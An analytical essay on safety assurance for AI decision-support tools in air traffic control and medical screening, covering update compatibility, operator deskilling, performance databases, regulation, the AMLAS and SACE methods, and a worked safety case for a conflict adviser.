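In an invented example, a conflict-detection tool makes 1,000 predictions, 800 about aircraft in level flight and 200 about climbing aircraft. It is correct in 98% of the level-flight cases and 58% of the climbs, or 90% overall. The developer then releases an update that is correct 92% of the time in both situations.

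| | Level flight (800) | Climbing (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the update | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Wrong after the update | 64 | 16 | 80 |

A controller has learned to check every climb prediction and catches every error in them, but accepts level-flight predictions unchecked. Before the update, the controller accepts 16 wrong predictions. After it, the controller checks in the same way and accepts 64, although the tool has become more accurate overall.

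The general calculation is

errors accepted = n₁e₁(1 − c₁) + n₂e₂(1 − c₂) + …

where, for each kind of situation, n is the number of predictions, e is the share that are wrong and c is the share of those errors that the operator catches. An accuracy test measures only n and e. The value of the controller's habit comes from c being high where e is high, and the update has separated the two.

The controller's own experience would also be misleading. The controller used to find 84 errors when checking 200 climbs and now finds 16, so the tool seems much better. The controller isn't looking for errors in level flight, so the 64 there go unnoticed unless one leads to an incident. The controller could sincerely tell colleagues that the new version is a great improvement.

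For this controller, the old version was the better tool. Errors are now equally common everywhere, so there is no pattern to relearn, and the only way to get back to 16 accepted errors is to check about 800 predictions instead of 200. The controller may not have time for that.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants in an online task learned when they could rely on an AI adviser. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate adviser that made mistakes in different places, and people and AI together performed worse. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If a tester ran both versions of the invented tool on the same 1,000 cases, the new one would get at least 48 level-flight cases wrong that the old one had got right. Developers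 can train a model to avoid new errors of this kind, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate overall.

An operating organisation should ask how accurate an updated tool is in each situation that its staff treat differently, and pay most attention to situations where they seldom check the tool's output. Someone must first find out what staff check. If accuracy has fallen in one of these situations, the organisation could refuse the update, ask for a more compatible version, or retrain staff before installing it. A notice that "accuracy has improved from 90% to 92%" would be worse than no notice, because it would encourage staff to check less.

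Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers use shortcuts and unspoken understandings with colleagues they know well, but work more formally and make their intentions more explicit with someone who has only recently qualified. Training for a new version of a tool could ask controllers to treat it like a newly qualified colleague until they had practised with it in a simulator, on cases chosen to show what had changed. This would be hard to sustain if updates arrived every few weeks. Lee and See note that some people adjust their trust a good deal when automation becomes more or less capable and others hardly at all, so instructors would have to check that each controller had changed their habits.

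### Weaknesses in what operators know

Procter and Rouncefield did not measure how accurately controllers told spurious warnings from genuine ones. They reason that because air traffic control is safe even though its tools are not completely dependable, controllers' skill in recognising bad output is important. That is plausible, but safety also depends on procedures, pilots and onboard collision-avoidance equipment, so a good safety record does not prove that each kind of dismissal is sound. The sample was also small, and people who agree to discuss their work may remember their good judgements better than their bad ones.

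Good evidence from elsewhere shows that operators can misjudge a tool. In the breast screening experiments with wrong prompts, several readers did not notice that the tool was missing more cancers than before. They had the same difficulty as the controller after the update, because people learn about a tool's errors mainly from the cases they check.

Experience also reveals large differences much more readily than small ones. Twenty climb predictions from the old version of the invented tool would contain about eight errors, so a trainee would soon become suspicious. But 50 level-flight predictions would contain an average of one error before the update and four after it. With numbers that small, a controller could easily attribute the change to bad luck.

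The organisation can make up for this by checking a random sample of the predictions that staff normally accept. Suppose it checks 100 level-flight predictions after every update and investigates if five or more are wrong. This would detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 8% about 91% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time if the rate had stayed at 2%. Analysts could check the predictions later using recorded traffic, without adding to the control room's workload.

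Groups of operators also learn different things. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield that the differences between watches were slight, but an assurer can't assume that they are harmless. If one watch checks a type of prediction and another doesn't, either the first is wasting effort or the second is taking a risk. The difference identifies a belief worth testing. The result could then go into the training for both watches, which would be better than letting new controllers pick up the habits of whichever group they join.

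### Whether skills fade

An operator can check a tool only if they can do at least part of its job. If using the tool weakens that ability, they may still know which outputs need checking but no longer be able to check them properly.

The best-known evidence comes from the Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software for spotting growths. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years'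 experience.

The share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28% to 22% (a difference of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the second period.

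The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the season or other changes over time could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The word "deskilling" also needs care, because doctors with decades of practice probably did not lose the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months, though they may have started to search less actively. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so most of the missed growths were probably less serious.

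Two later studies did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
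|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more while using AI. Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after they used it. However, three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors who are still learning may improve enough to hide a loss of skill.

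Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' performance fell because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may wear off once the AI has gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms for three years, and found no decline in detection in the rooms without it. The Polish and Norwegian results may also differ because the Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegians ignored polyps smaller than five millimetres. If AI mainly makes doctors less attentive to tiny growths, the Norwegian study could not have detected that effect.

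The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, although *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. None of the colonoscopy studies covers years of constant use, or people who trained with AI from the start.

Controllers could face a bigger change than these doctors, who went on doing every examination themselves. Procter and Rouncefield consider two ways of using an AI agent. In one, it recommends actions and the controller accepts or rejects them. In the other, it controls the sector while the controller supervises and intervenes if necessary. They associate the risk of losing skills with the second. UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to remain qualified for their sectors, but this minimum protects a skill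 only if they use it during those hours. The Civil Aviation Authority would have to decide whether 14 hours of watching an agent counted. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, continued hands-on controlling, and training in how the agents work and their limits.

### A searchable system biography

The radiologists kept their biography of the old mammography tool in their memories. Procter and colleagues propose turning it into a shared database. For each case, the database would store the image, the tool's output and, once known, the correct answer. It would also store the explanations users consulted, their decisions and the reasons they gave, from screening through to treatment. It could include the cases the developer used to train the tool.

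A radiologist with a doubtful new case could then search for similar ones. For example, the AI might give a low score to a woman with dense breasts and a small cluster of bright specks. The radiologist could look up earlier women with the same features, examined on the same make of machine, and see how often the AI was right and what colleagues did. Finding no similar cases would also be useful, because it would suggest that the new case is an outlier and that the AI's output may be less reliable. A cancer team could consult the same record in its meeting, and trainees could use it to learn the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

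A search establishes more about the AI's accuracy when it finds more matches. If the radiologist finds 40 earlier cases and the AI was right in 38, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such cases runs from about 83% to 99%. Adding another feature to the search makes the matches more relevant but may leave only eight. Even if the AI was right in all eight, the interval would extend down to about 63%. Operators would need to see these intervals along with the matches, or they could place too much confidence in a few cases.

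The database would also need to record whether each woman had cancer, which can take years to establish. Further tests usually settle this for women whom radiologists recall, but a cancer missed in a woman who isn't recalled may come to light only at her next screening, normally three years later in the UK. Until then, the database would probably show a low AI score for her as correct, so the most recent entries would always make the tool look better than it was.

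The same database could reveal drift, a gradual change in a tool's performance as patients, equipment or practices change. Some signs of drift would appear quickly. For example, if a centre screens 2,000 women a month with a tool that usually flags 5% of them, it would expect about 100 flags a month. Chance alone would produce more than 130 only about once in several hundred months, so a count that high would justify an immediate investigation.

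A problem would take much longer to detect from missed cancers. About 12 of the 2,000 women would have cancer. If the tool went from missing 10% of these cancers to missing 20%, the average number missed would rise from 1.2 a month to 2.4. The centre would need most of a year's cases to distinguish this rise reliably from chance, and would then have to wait for the cancers to be diagnosed. Combining data from many centres would speed up detection, but could hide a fault that affected only one of them.

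Procter and colleagues proposed the database but did not build or test it. They acknowledged that making it easy for different kinds of staff to search would be a considerable design problem.

### Good reasons for bad records

People who did not take part in the work would have trouble interpreting such a database. Garfinkel and Bittner met this problem with the psychiatric clinic's incomplete files. "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter of Garfinkel's 1967 book, attributes the gaps to "normal, natural troubles" rather than carelessness. The staff were reporting on their own work, and they wrote what they thought was right under the clinic's procedures.

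The clinic's files made a poor actuarial record, Garfinkel's term for a record from which a stranger can count things. The staff had written them to record a "therapeutic contract" between the clinic and the patient. To read a file this way, people had to know the patient, the colleagues who had written in it, how the clinic worked at the time and how its staff normally read such files. Garfinkel noticed that the students who extracted statistics from the files relied on their own understanding of the clinic to decide what an entry meant. Their figures were supposed to describe how the clinic worked, but partly reflected what the students had already assumed about it.

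The record of a conflict warning could mislead a reader in the same way. Suppose the log shows that a warning appeared, the controller dismissed it after three seconds, and the aircraft passed eight miles apart. A developer would probably count the warning as a false alarm, but a colleague on the watch might know that the controller had already planned the turn that kept the aircraft apart. If the developer used thousands of such entries to train the next version, the tool could learn not to warn of real conflicts that good controllers resolve early.

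Requiring a reason for every dismissal might not solve this. A busy controller would pick whichever reason was quickest, and the database would look complete without being any more informative. It would be better to have experienced controllers go through a sample of entries with the analyst and explain what was happening in each. Fieldworkers could help by recording how staff come to make the entries.

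The proposed database would also have conflicting purposes. Procter and colleagues want it to help users judge new cases, teach staff, reveal drift and provide an actuarial record of how people reached decisions. They observe that screening forms already have to satisfy both colleagues and possible later investigators. But a radiologist who expects investigators to read a note may leave out the most useful part, such as "I nearly missed this because there was no mark". Aviation law in the EU and the UK partly addresses this problem. Employers generally may not punish staff for what they disclose in safety incident reports, except in cases of serious misconduct. Hospitals and air traffic services could similarly protect notes about a tool's behaviour and keep them separate from the automatic log.

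### Monitoring and updates under current rules

Regulators already require much of the monitoring that Procter and colleagues call for. Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply, providers will have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Organisations that use the system will have to monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Six months may be enough to investigate a sudden fault, but European screening programmes usually invite women every two or three years, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the relevant log before many missed cancers came to light. Under the Act, monitoring should also cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but the Act does not specifically mention changes in how much users check a system's output.

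Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices in Great Britain have had stronger duties to gather safety data from devices in use and report serious incidents. These duties cover AI software that counts as a medical device, but they depend heavily on someone noticing that something has gone wrong. Staff may not report an AI error that a colleague caught in time, though a system biography would need to include such errors.

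The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" for updates with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider specified in advance and that were part of the original assessment. This is a sensible way to allow improvements, but if a plan's only test was that overall accuracy must not fall, the invented update would pass easily. To prevent this, a regulator could require the plan to set a separate limit for each situation in which users normally accept the output unchecked.

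Aviation's general rules come closest to what the example requires. Under an EU regulation that the UK kept after Brexit, an air traffic service that changes its "functional system" must assess the safety of the change and set criteria for monitoring it afterwards. The functional system includes people and procedures as well as equipment, so the assessment should cover how controllers use the new version. But controllers' habit of checking climb predictions and accepting level-flight ones may not appear in any written procedure. An air traffic service could retest the software, confirm that the official procedures had not changed, and still miss the 64 errors unless it also asked controllers which predictions they check.

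## Writing the safety case and deciding on approval

A safety case can include evidence about how people work with an AI tool, but the best-developed British methods for writing one give much more guidance on testing the software. This is a serious gap for decision support tools, because their safety depends on what operators do with the output. A team could follow these methods carefully and produce hundreds of pages about a conflict-detection tool but only a few untested claims about the controllers who use it.

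### How a safety case fits together

Engineers build a safety case from claims, each of which needs evidence and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a tool predicts 99% of conflicts early enough for a controller to act, and the evidence is a log of its predictions for last year's traffic. The log alone shows only how the tool did last year, so the argument has to explain why it supports the claim, for example because next year's traffic will be similar and an independent team judged which predictions were right.

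The claim also has a context, such as one version of the software in one sector with a particular radar feed. It depends on assumptions that the developer doesn't prove, such as that controllers enter every clearance promptly. If the context changes or an assumption turns out to be false, the claim loses its support, even if the tool is as safe as before.

Many engineers draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and the engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They can also start from a pattern, a ready-made tree with blanks for the details. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends patterns because they save effort and spread good practice, but warns that using one inappropriately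 can be dangerous. For example, the developer of a system that warns controllers could fill in every blank of a pattern meant for automatic brakes without considering what a controller does with a warning.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other criticisms of safety cases, including a lack of guidance on building good arguments, poor handling of uncertainty, and confirmation bias. Confirmation bias is hard to avoid when the safety case's author has the job of showing that a system is safe. It helps to write beside each claim what observation would defeat it, and then to look for that observation.

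### AMLAS for the learned component

Researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It has six stages, which the developer repeats as problems emerge. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with software that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images.

| Stage | What the developer does | Stop-sign example |
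|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out from the car's hazards what the component must do | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in under 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Translates this into measures that suit a learned model | Score at least 0.90 for detecting and locating signs, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Gathers relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Remove German signs that UK roads don't have, and add artificial images of heavy rain |
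| 4. Learning | Trains several models, records the reasons for each choice and selects one | Pick the best balance between missed signs and false ones |
| 5. Verification | Arranges independent tests on difficult data that the developers have not used | Add fog until the score drops below 0.90, then compare that with the fog the car will meet |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the component, tests it again and monitors it | Repeat the tests, because the car's computer runs a compressed version of the model |

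The limit on false signs shows how much a component can depend on the rest of the system. At 30 frames a second, a detector that only just met the limit would report a non-existent stop sign about every three seconds. The car would be unusable unless other software made it brake only after a sign had appeared in several frames. In a control room, the controller does this filtering, so the developer of a conflict-detection tool cannot set an acceptable false-alarm rate without knowing how controllers deal with false alarms.

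Accuracy tests can also miss a hazard. One team applied AMLAS to a decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, and new hazards became apparent only after installation. In one, the tool correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue. A test of its diagnoses would count this as a success, but a pathologist who relied on the markings could presumably underestimate the cancer. Paterson and colleagues conclude that hazard analysis has to continue while a tool is in use.

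The method has acknowledged limits. It mainly suits models trained on labelled examples and needs more work for those that learn by trial and error. Developers also have to combine it with guidance on the whole system.

### SACE for the system in its surroundings

York's guidance on whole systems, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, has eight stages. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised it in July 2026 for the first time in four years, mainly changing the documents and the argument pattern for the last stage, verification.

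One example is a robot that delivers packages around an office. The developer first defines where the robot will work, in enough detail to include glass doors, which some sensors cannot detect. Next, for every decision the robot makes, the developer compares what is in the corridor with what the robot has detected and what it could do. One hazardous scenario is that the robot fails to detect a person in its path and continues at full speed. In the third stage, the developer sets safety requirements for the robot as a whole, such as a lower speed after a sensor fails.

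Engineers then divide these requirements among the robot's parts (stage four) and justify the design (stage five), for instance by showing that a backup sensor will not fail for the same reason as the main one. In stage six they look for hazards that the design has introduced. Stage seven covers conditions outside those the developer defined at the start, in which the robot may have to stop or hand over control to a person. Finally, they verify the robot through testing, mathematical proof or both.

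Hawkins and colleagues discuss human operators most fully at stage seven. They cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to regain stable steering control after automation handed over. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. They also warn that people are poor at monitoring for long periods, lose skills they rarely use and may override a system that was behaving safely. SACE requires developers to assess the handover, but these warnings are in a note, and notes in SACE are advice, so developers need not study the people who would take over.

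SACE also starts from a definition of "sufficiently safe" that someone else has to supply. Hawkins and colleagues show how hard this is by citing a UK Law Commission consultation on how safe self-driving cars should be. The options were as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, and safer than the average driver. None won a majority. They also point out that the people exposed to a risk, such as air passengers, are often not the people who accept it.

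The guidance covers systems that can make decisions without direct human control, so an assurer would have to adapt it for a tool that only advises. It also stops at deployment. Lloyd's Register Foundation describes a broader York framework, the BIG Argument, which combines SACE and AMLAS with a method for ethical assurance.

### Methods for studying the wider work system

*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects that York's assurance programme had supported. Seven were in health and social care, four concerned road vehicles and two were in aviation. Only one had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. This project, ASSIST, took software already piloted in Copenhagen and adapted it for the Welsh ambulance service, where it would monitor emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

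Other projects had consulted users or called their work human-centred. One had trained a neural network to predict how quickly a driver would take back control of a car. Preston and colleagues accept that this project deals with how a person interacts with a machine, but they want assurers to consider the whole setting, including workload, staffing and skills.

The count is probably a little harsh. Preston and colleagues were arguing for a new assurance framework, and their own table describes a project on medication as focusing on the clinical system instead of the technology. They also do not show that any project missed a hazard because of the omission. But even two or three out of 22 would be low for a programme devoted to safety.

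ASSIST used the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff, then organised the findings under six headings to see how these affect one another: people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment. Suppose an alert appears while a call handler is working through a compulsory list of questions in a noisy room, with a target for call length. The handler may finish the questions before looking at the alert, and no test of the software would reveal that delay.

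An ethnomethodologist could watch the same calls without starting from headings, and would ask how the handler decides that an alert justifies breaking off and how a colleague at the next desk can tell that the decision was sensible. SEIPS makes a team less likely to forget about noise or staffing, and it lets two teams compare their results heading by heading. Ethnomethodology is more likely to find a practice that no heading suggests, such as a glance that everyone in the room treats as a check. SEIPS seems the better starting point for most safety cases because its findings are easier to attach to claims. Ethnomethodological fieldwork is worth adding when a claim depends on exactly how people do something.

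A few of the York projects used other methods from human factors and safety engineering:

- In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. They then ask how each action could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or the wrong length. A controller might, for example, give a clearance too late after waiting for the tool's advice.
- In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they look for ordinary variations that become dangerous in combination, such as a late handover, a busy radio channel and a delay in entering data.
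- In a Wizard of Oz trial, a hidden person plays the part of the software. One project used this to try out automated tools for air traffic control before anyone had built them.

These methods are systematic, but their results depend on what the people using them know about the work. If analysts copy "assistant checks every flight" from a manual into an STPA diagram, the analysis will include a safeguard that may not exist. Fieldwork can correct the diagram before anyone relies on it.

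### A safety argument for a conflict adviser

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* sketches an assurance case for a hypothetical trial in which a learning agent recommends clearances to a controller in one London sector. This section uses a simpler invented example, in which a tool predicts conflicts and suggests clearances to resolve them. The top claim is that controllers can use version 1 of the tool safely in one sector at its current staffing and traffic levels, and five narrower claims support it.

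| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives timely warning of at least 99% of conflicts in each kind of traffic | Component tests on recorded and simulated flights | Any kind of traffic, such as steep climbs, in which it misses more than 1% |
| Its suggestions keep aircraft apart even if a pilot climbs slowly or loses radio contact | Instructors' judgements, as in Machine Basic Training, followed by automated tests for the faults they identify | A suggestion that is safe only if the aircraft climbs exactly as predicted |
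| Controllers resolve at least 99% of the conflicts that the tool misses | Joint simulator trials with planted errors | A lower figure, or one group of controllers who do much worse than the rest |
| Controllers enter clearances promptly, so the tool works from current plans | Fieldwork on several shifts, with system logs | Controllers who give several clearances by radio before entering any of them |
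| The air traffic service will notice if the tool or its use changes | Monitoring records and repeated trials and fieldwork | An update that goes live before anyone has asked which outputs controllers check |

The claims depend on one another. Let a conflict be any situation in which aircraft would come too close if nobody acted. Then

unresolved conflicts = conflicts × share the tool misses × share of those that controllers also miss

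If there are 10,000 conflicts a year and both shares are 1%, one conflict a year goes unresolved and other defences, such as onboard collision-avoidance equipment, have to deal with it.

Suppose a fieldworker finds that controllers fall behind with their entries in busy periods. According to the logs, this affects 2% of conflicts, and the tool misses half of those because its plans are out of date. Its overall miss rate becomes 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or 1.98%. Busy controllers may also catch fewer of its misses. If they catch 95% instead of 99%, about ten conflicts a year go unresolved. The software has not changed and would still pass a component test that used complete records.

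The regulator could still approve the tool. The service could make data entry quicker or limit traffic in the sector, then check whether the delays have stopped. The fieldworker can help explain why the entries are late, but the logs are better for measuring how often it happens.

The claim about controllers' performance would be the hardest to establish. To show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 1% of the tool's errors, they would have to catch all of about 300 planted errors. Thirty controllers could face ten each, if they are similar enough for their results to be pooled. But anyone who meets ten errors in a few sessions will start looking for them, and may do much better than in an ordinary week.

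### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that approving a system on untested assumptions about its users can be dangerous. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor made flight-control software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was not AI, but Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct it if it went wrong.

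The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assessment in a September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and promptly counter it with the flight controls and a memorised procedure. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which approved the aircraft, allowed such assumptions.

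Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controls, as the software would have. But it did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement, which on the real flights also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The board found that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. Another crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash and landed safely, so the expected response was possible, but a safety assessment has to show that crews will respond correctly nearly every time.

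The board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration work with industry and human-factors experts on robust ways to validate assumptions about pilots' responses. The recommendation supports realistic joint testing more directly than it supports fieldwork, because observers in the cockpit could not have watched pilots deal with a fault that had not yet occurred. But they could have recorded how crews cope with several ordinary alerts at once, which might have made the simulation more realistic.

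A tester of the conflict adviser could make the same mistake by planting a missed conflict in an otherwise normal session. If a failing radar feed is the likely cause of a miss, the session should also include all the other problems the failing feed would cause.

### What the ethnomethodologists recommend

Procter and Rouncefield accept imperfect tools as long as controllers know the tools' trust contours. They therefore want AI agents to behave clearly enough for controllers to learn those contours from experience. They also consider informal learning among colleagues "just as important as" formal training, and treat both as part of a "trust architecture", their term for the technical and human arrangements that keep air traffic control safe despite everyday troubles. They are still investigating how this architecture might have to change if controllers begin to work with AI agents.

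The ethnomethodological studies do not include a certification scheme or a way to tell a good trust architecture from a poor one, so an authority can only infer what to do with their findings.

It would probably ask how controllers learn a tool's weaknesses, who hears about a surprising output, and how newcomers find out what experienced colleagues know. It would also treat some organisational changes as safety changes. Suppose a service breaks up its watches and rosters controllers individually. The software and the training course stay the same, but controllers no longer spend months beside the same colleagues, so they may take longer to hear about a weakness in the tool. The service would then need to revise a safety case that cited informal learning, but not one that cited only the training course.

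Engineers already accept imperfect components and add backups, so doing the same with AI is not very radical. Making sure that operators can recognise the imperfections is harder. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that analysts look specifically for outputs that are "erroneous but credible". Controllers can guard against these only if they can tell from something about the situation, such as a climb, that they need to be careful. If such errors occur at random, controllers have no pattern to learn, and the tool itself has to be more dependable.

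Procter and Rouncefield did not measure the effect of either kind of learning, so "just as important" is a judgement. An authority could test what controllers have learned without observing all the conversations they learned it from. For example, an examiner could show controllers 50 recorded situations, ask which of the tool's predictions they would check, and compare their answers with the predictions that proved wrong. Poor results among newcomers would suggest that informal learning was too slow to rely on.

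### Comparing formal assurance with fieldwork

Formal tests are far easier to repeat than fieldwork. A tester can run the same 10,000 cases tomorrow and should get the same score. The choice of pass mark is less repeatable, since two teams using AMLAS could justify different thresholds, and Paterson and colleagues list precise safety measures among the open questions. Fieldwork is the hardest to repeat, especially if only the person who wrote the notes can interpret them. Instead of repeating the whole study, a regulator could send a second fieldworker to check one claim, such as whether controllers enter clearances promptly.

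Formal methods also have clearer rules on independence. AMLAS keeps the final test data away from the developers, and SACE suggests that reviewers of high-risk systems may need to come from another organisation. Fieldworkers have no equivalent rule. Procter and Rouncefield did their study as part of Project Bluebird, so a regulator could not treat their findings as independent evidence for a Bluebird agent, though this doesn't make the findings wrong. York's methods have a similar problem, because York researchers wrote most of the accounts of them, though Paterson and colleagues also cite work by outside teams.

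Both approaches take a lot of work. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for an automatic pedestrian brake. SACE adds 31 activities to an ordinary safety process. Several months of fieldwork may take less effort than this, but it cannot replace any of the component tests. Once a team has built an automated test, they can run it on the next version with little extra work, whereas a fieldworker has to go back to the control room.

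Fieldwork is weakest at detecting rare events. If an observer watches for 150 hours and never sees a controller fall behind with entries, the true rate could still be as high as once every 50 hours (at 95% confidence). A simulator can present the same problem hundreds of times in a day, but its designers can include only problems they have thought of. The prostate-cancer tool's markings show that some hazards emerge only in use. Fieldwork and continued monitoring are more likely to find these, though perhaps not before they affect a patient.

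Accuracy results and findings about people can both fail to transfer between sites. Preston and colleagues cite a study in which AI classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians, but lost that advantage on images unlike its training data. Findings about people may not even apply to the next shift in the same building. A hospital can rerun an accuracy test on its own images fairly quickly, but local working habits take longer to discover.

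### Approval for one setting or for general use

General approval lets a regulator examine a product once, thoroughly, on behalf of every buyer. Few hospitals could assess a deep-learning model from scratch, and some would do it badly. A product in wide use also generates more reports of rare faults. But the regulator has to assume how staff will use the product at places nobody has visited.

Approval for one setting avoids much of this guesswork. In the hypothetical London trial, the controller remains responsible for every clearance, a safety officer watches, and the system records each recommendation and what the controller did with it. The UK has no established route for certifying such an agent, and the trial is meant to supply evidence for one. But controllers are likely to take more care while a safety officer is watching, so the results might not hold even in the same sector after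 the officer leaves. Local approval can also depend too much on particular people. If one watch uses a tool safely because its members have worked with it for two years, the approval becomes doubtful when half of them retire.

Dividing the safety case between the product and the site is the most practical arrangement. NHS standards in England have long required one safety case from the manufacturer of health software and another from the organisation that installs it. Under EU rules adopted in 2023, EASA certifies equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart, while each air traffic service assesses how the equipment changes its own operation. The evidence for the local part is the weak point, because an organisation could write that part largely from its procedures manual.

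For the conflict adviser, the product's approval could cover the accuracy of its warnings and the safety of its suggestions, provided the traffic and data at each site resemble those in the tests. It would also list conditions for its use, including prompt entry of clearances. A new site would have to show that it meets these conditions, and would repeat the joint trials if its staffing or training differed. This need not take months, because the earlier fieldwork identified what to look for. A week of observation and the system logs might be enough to show whether controllers fall behind with their entries. If they do, the service should fix the problem before it switches the tool on, even though the product has its certificate.
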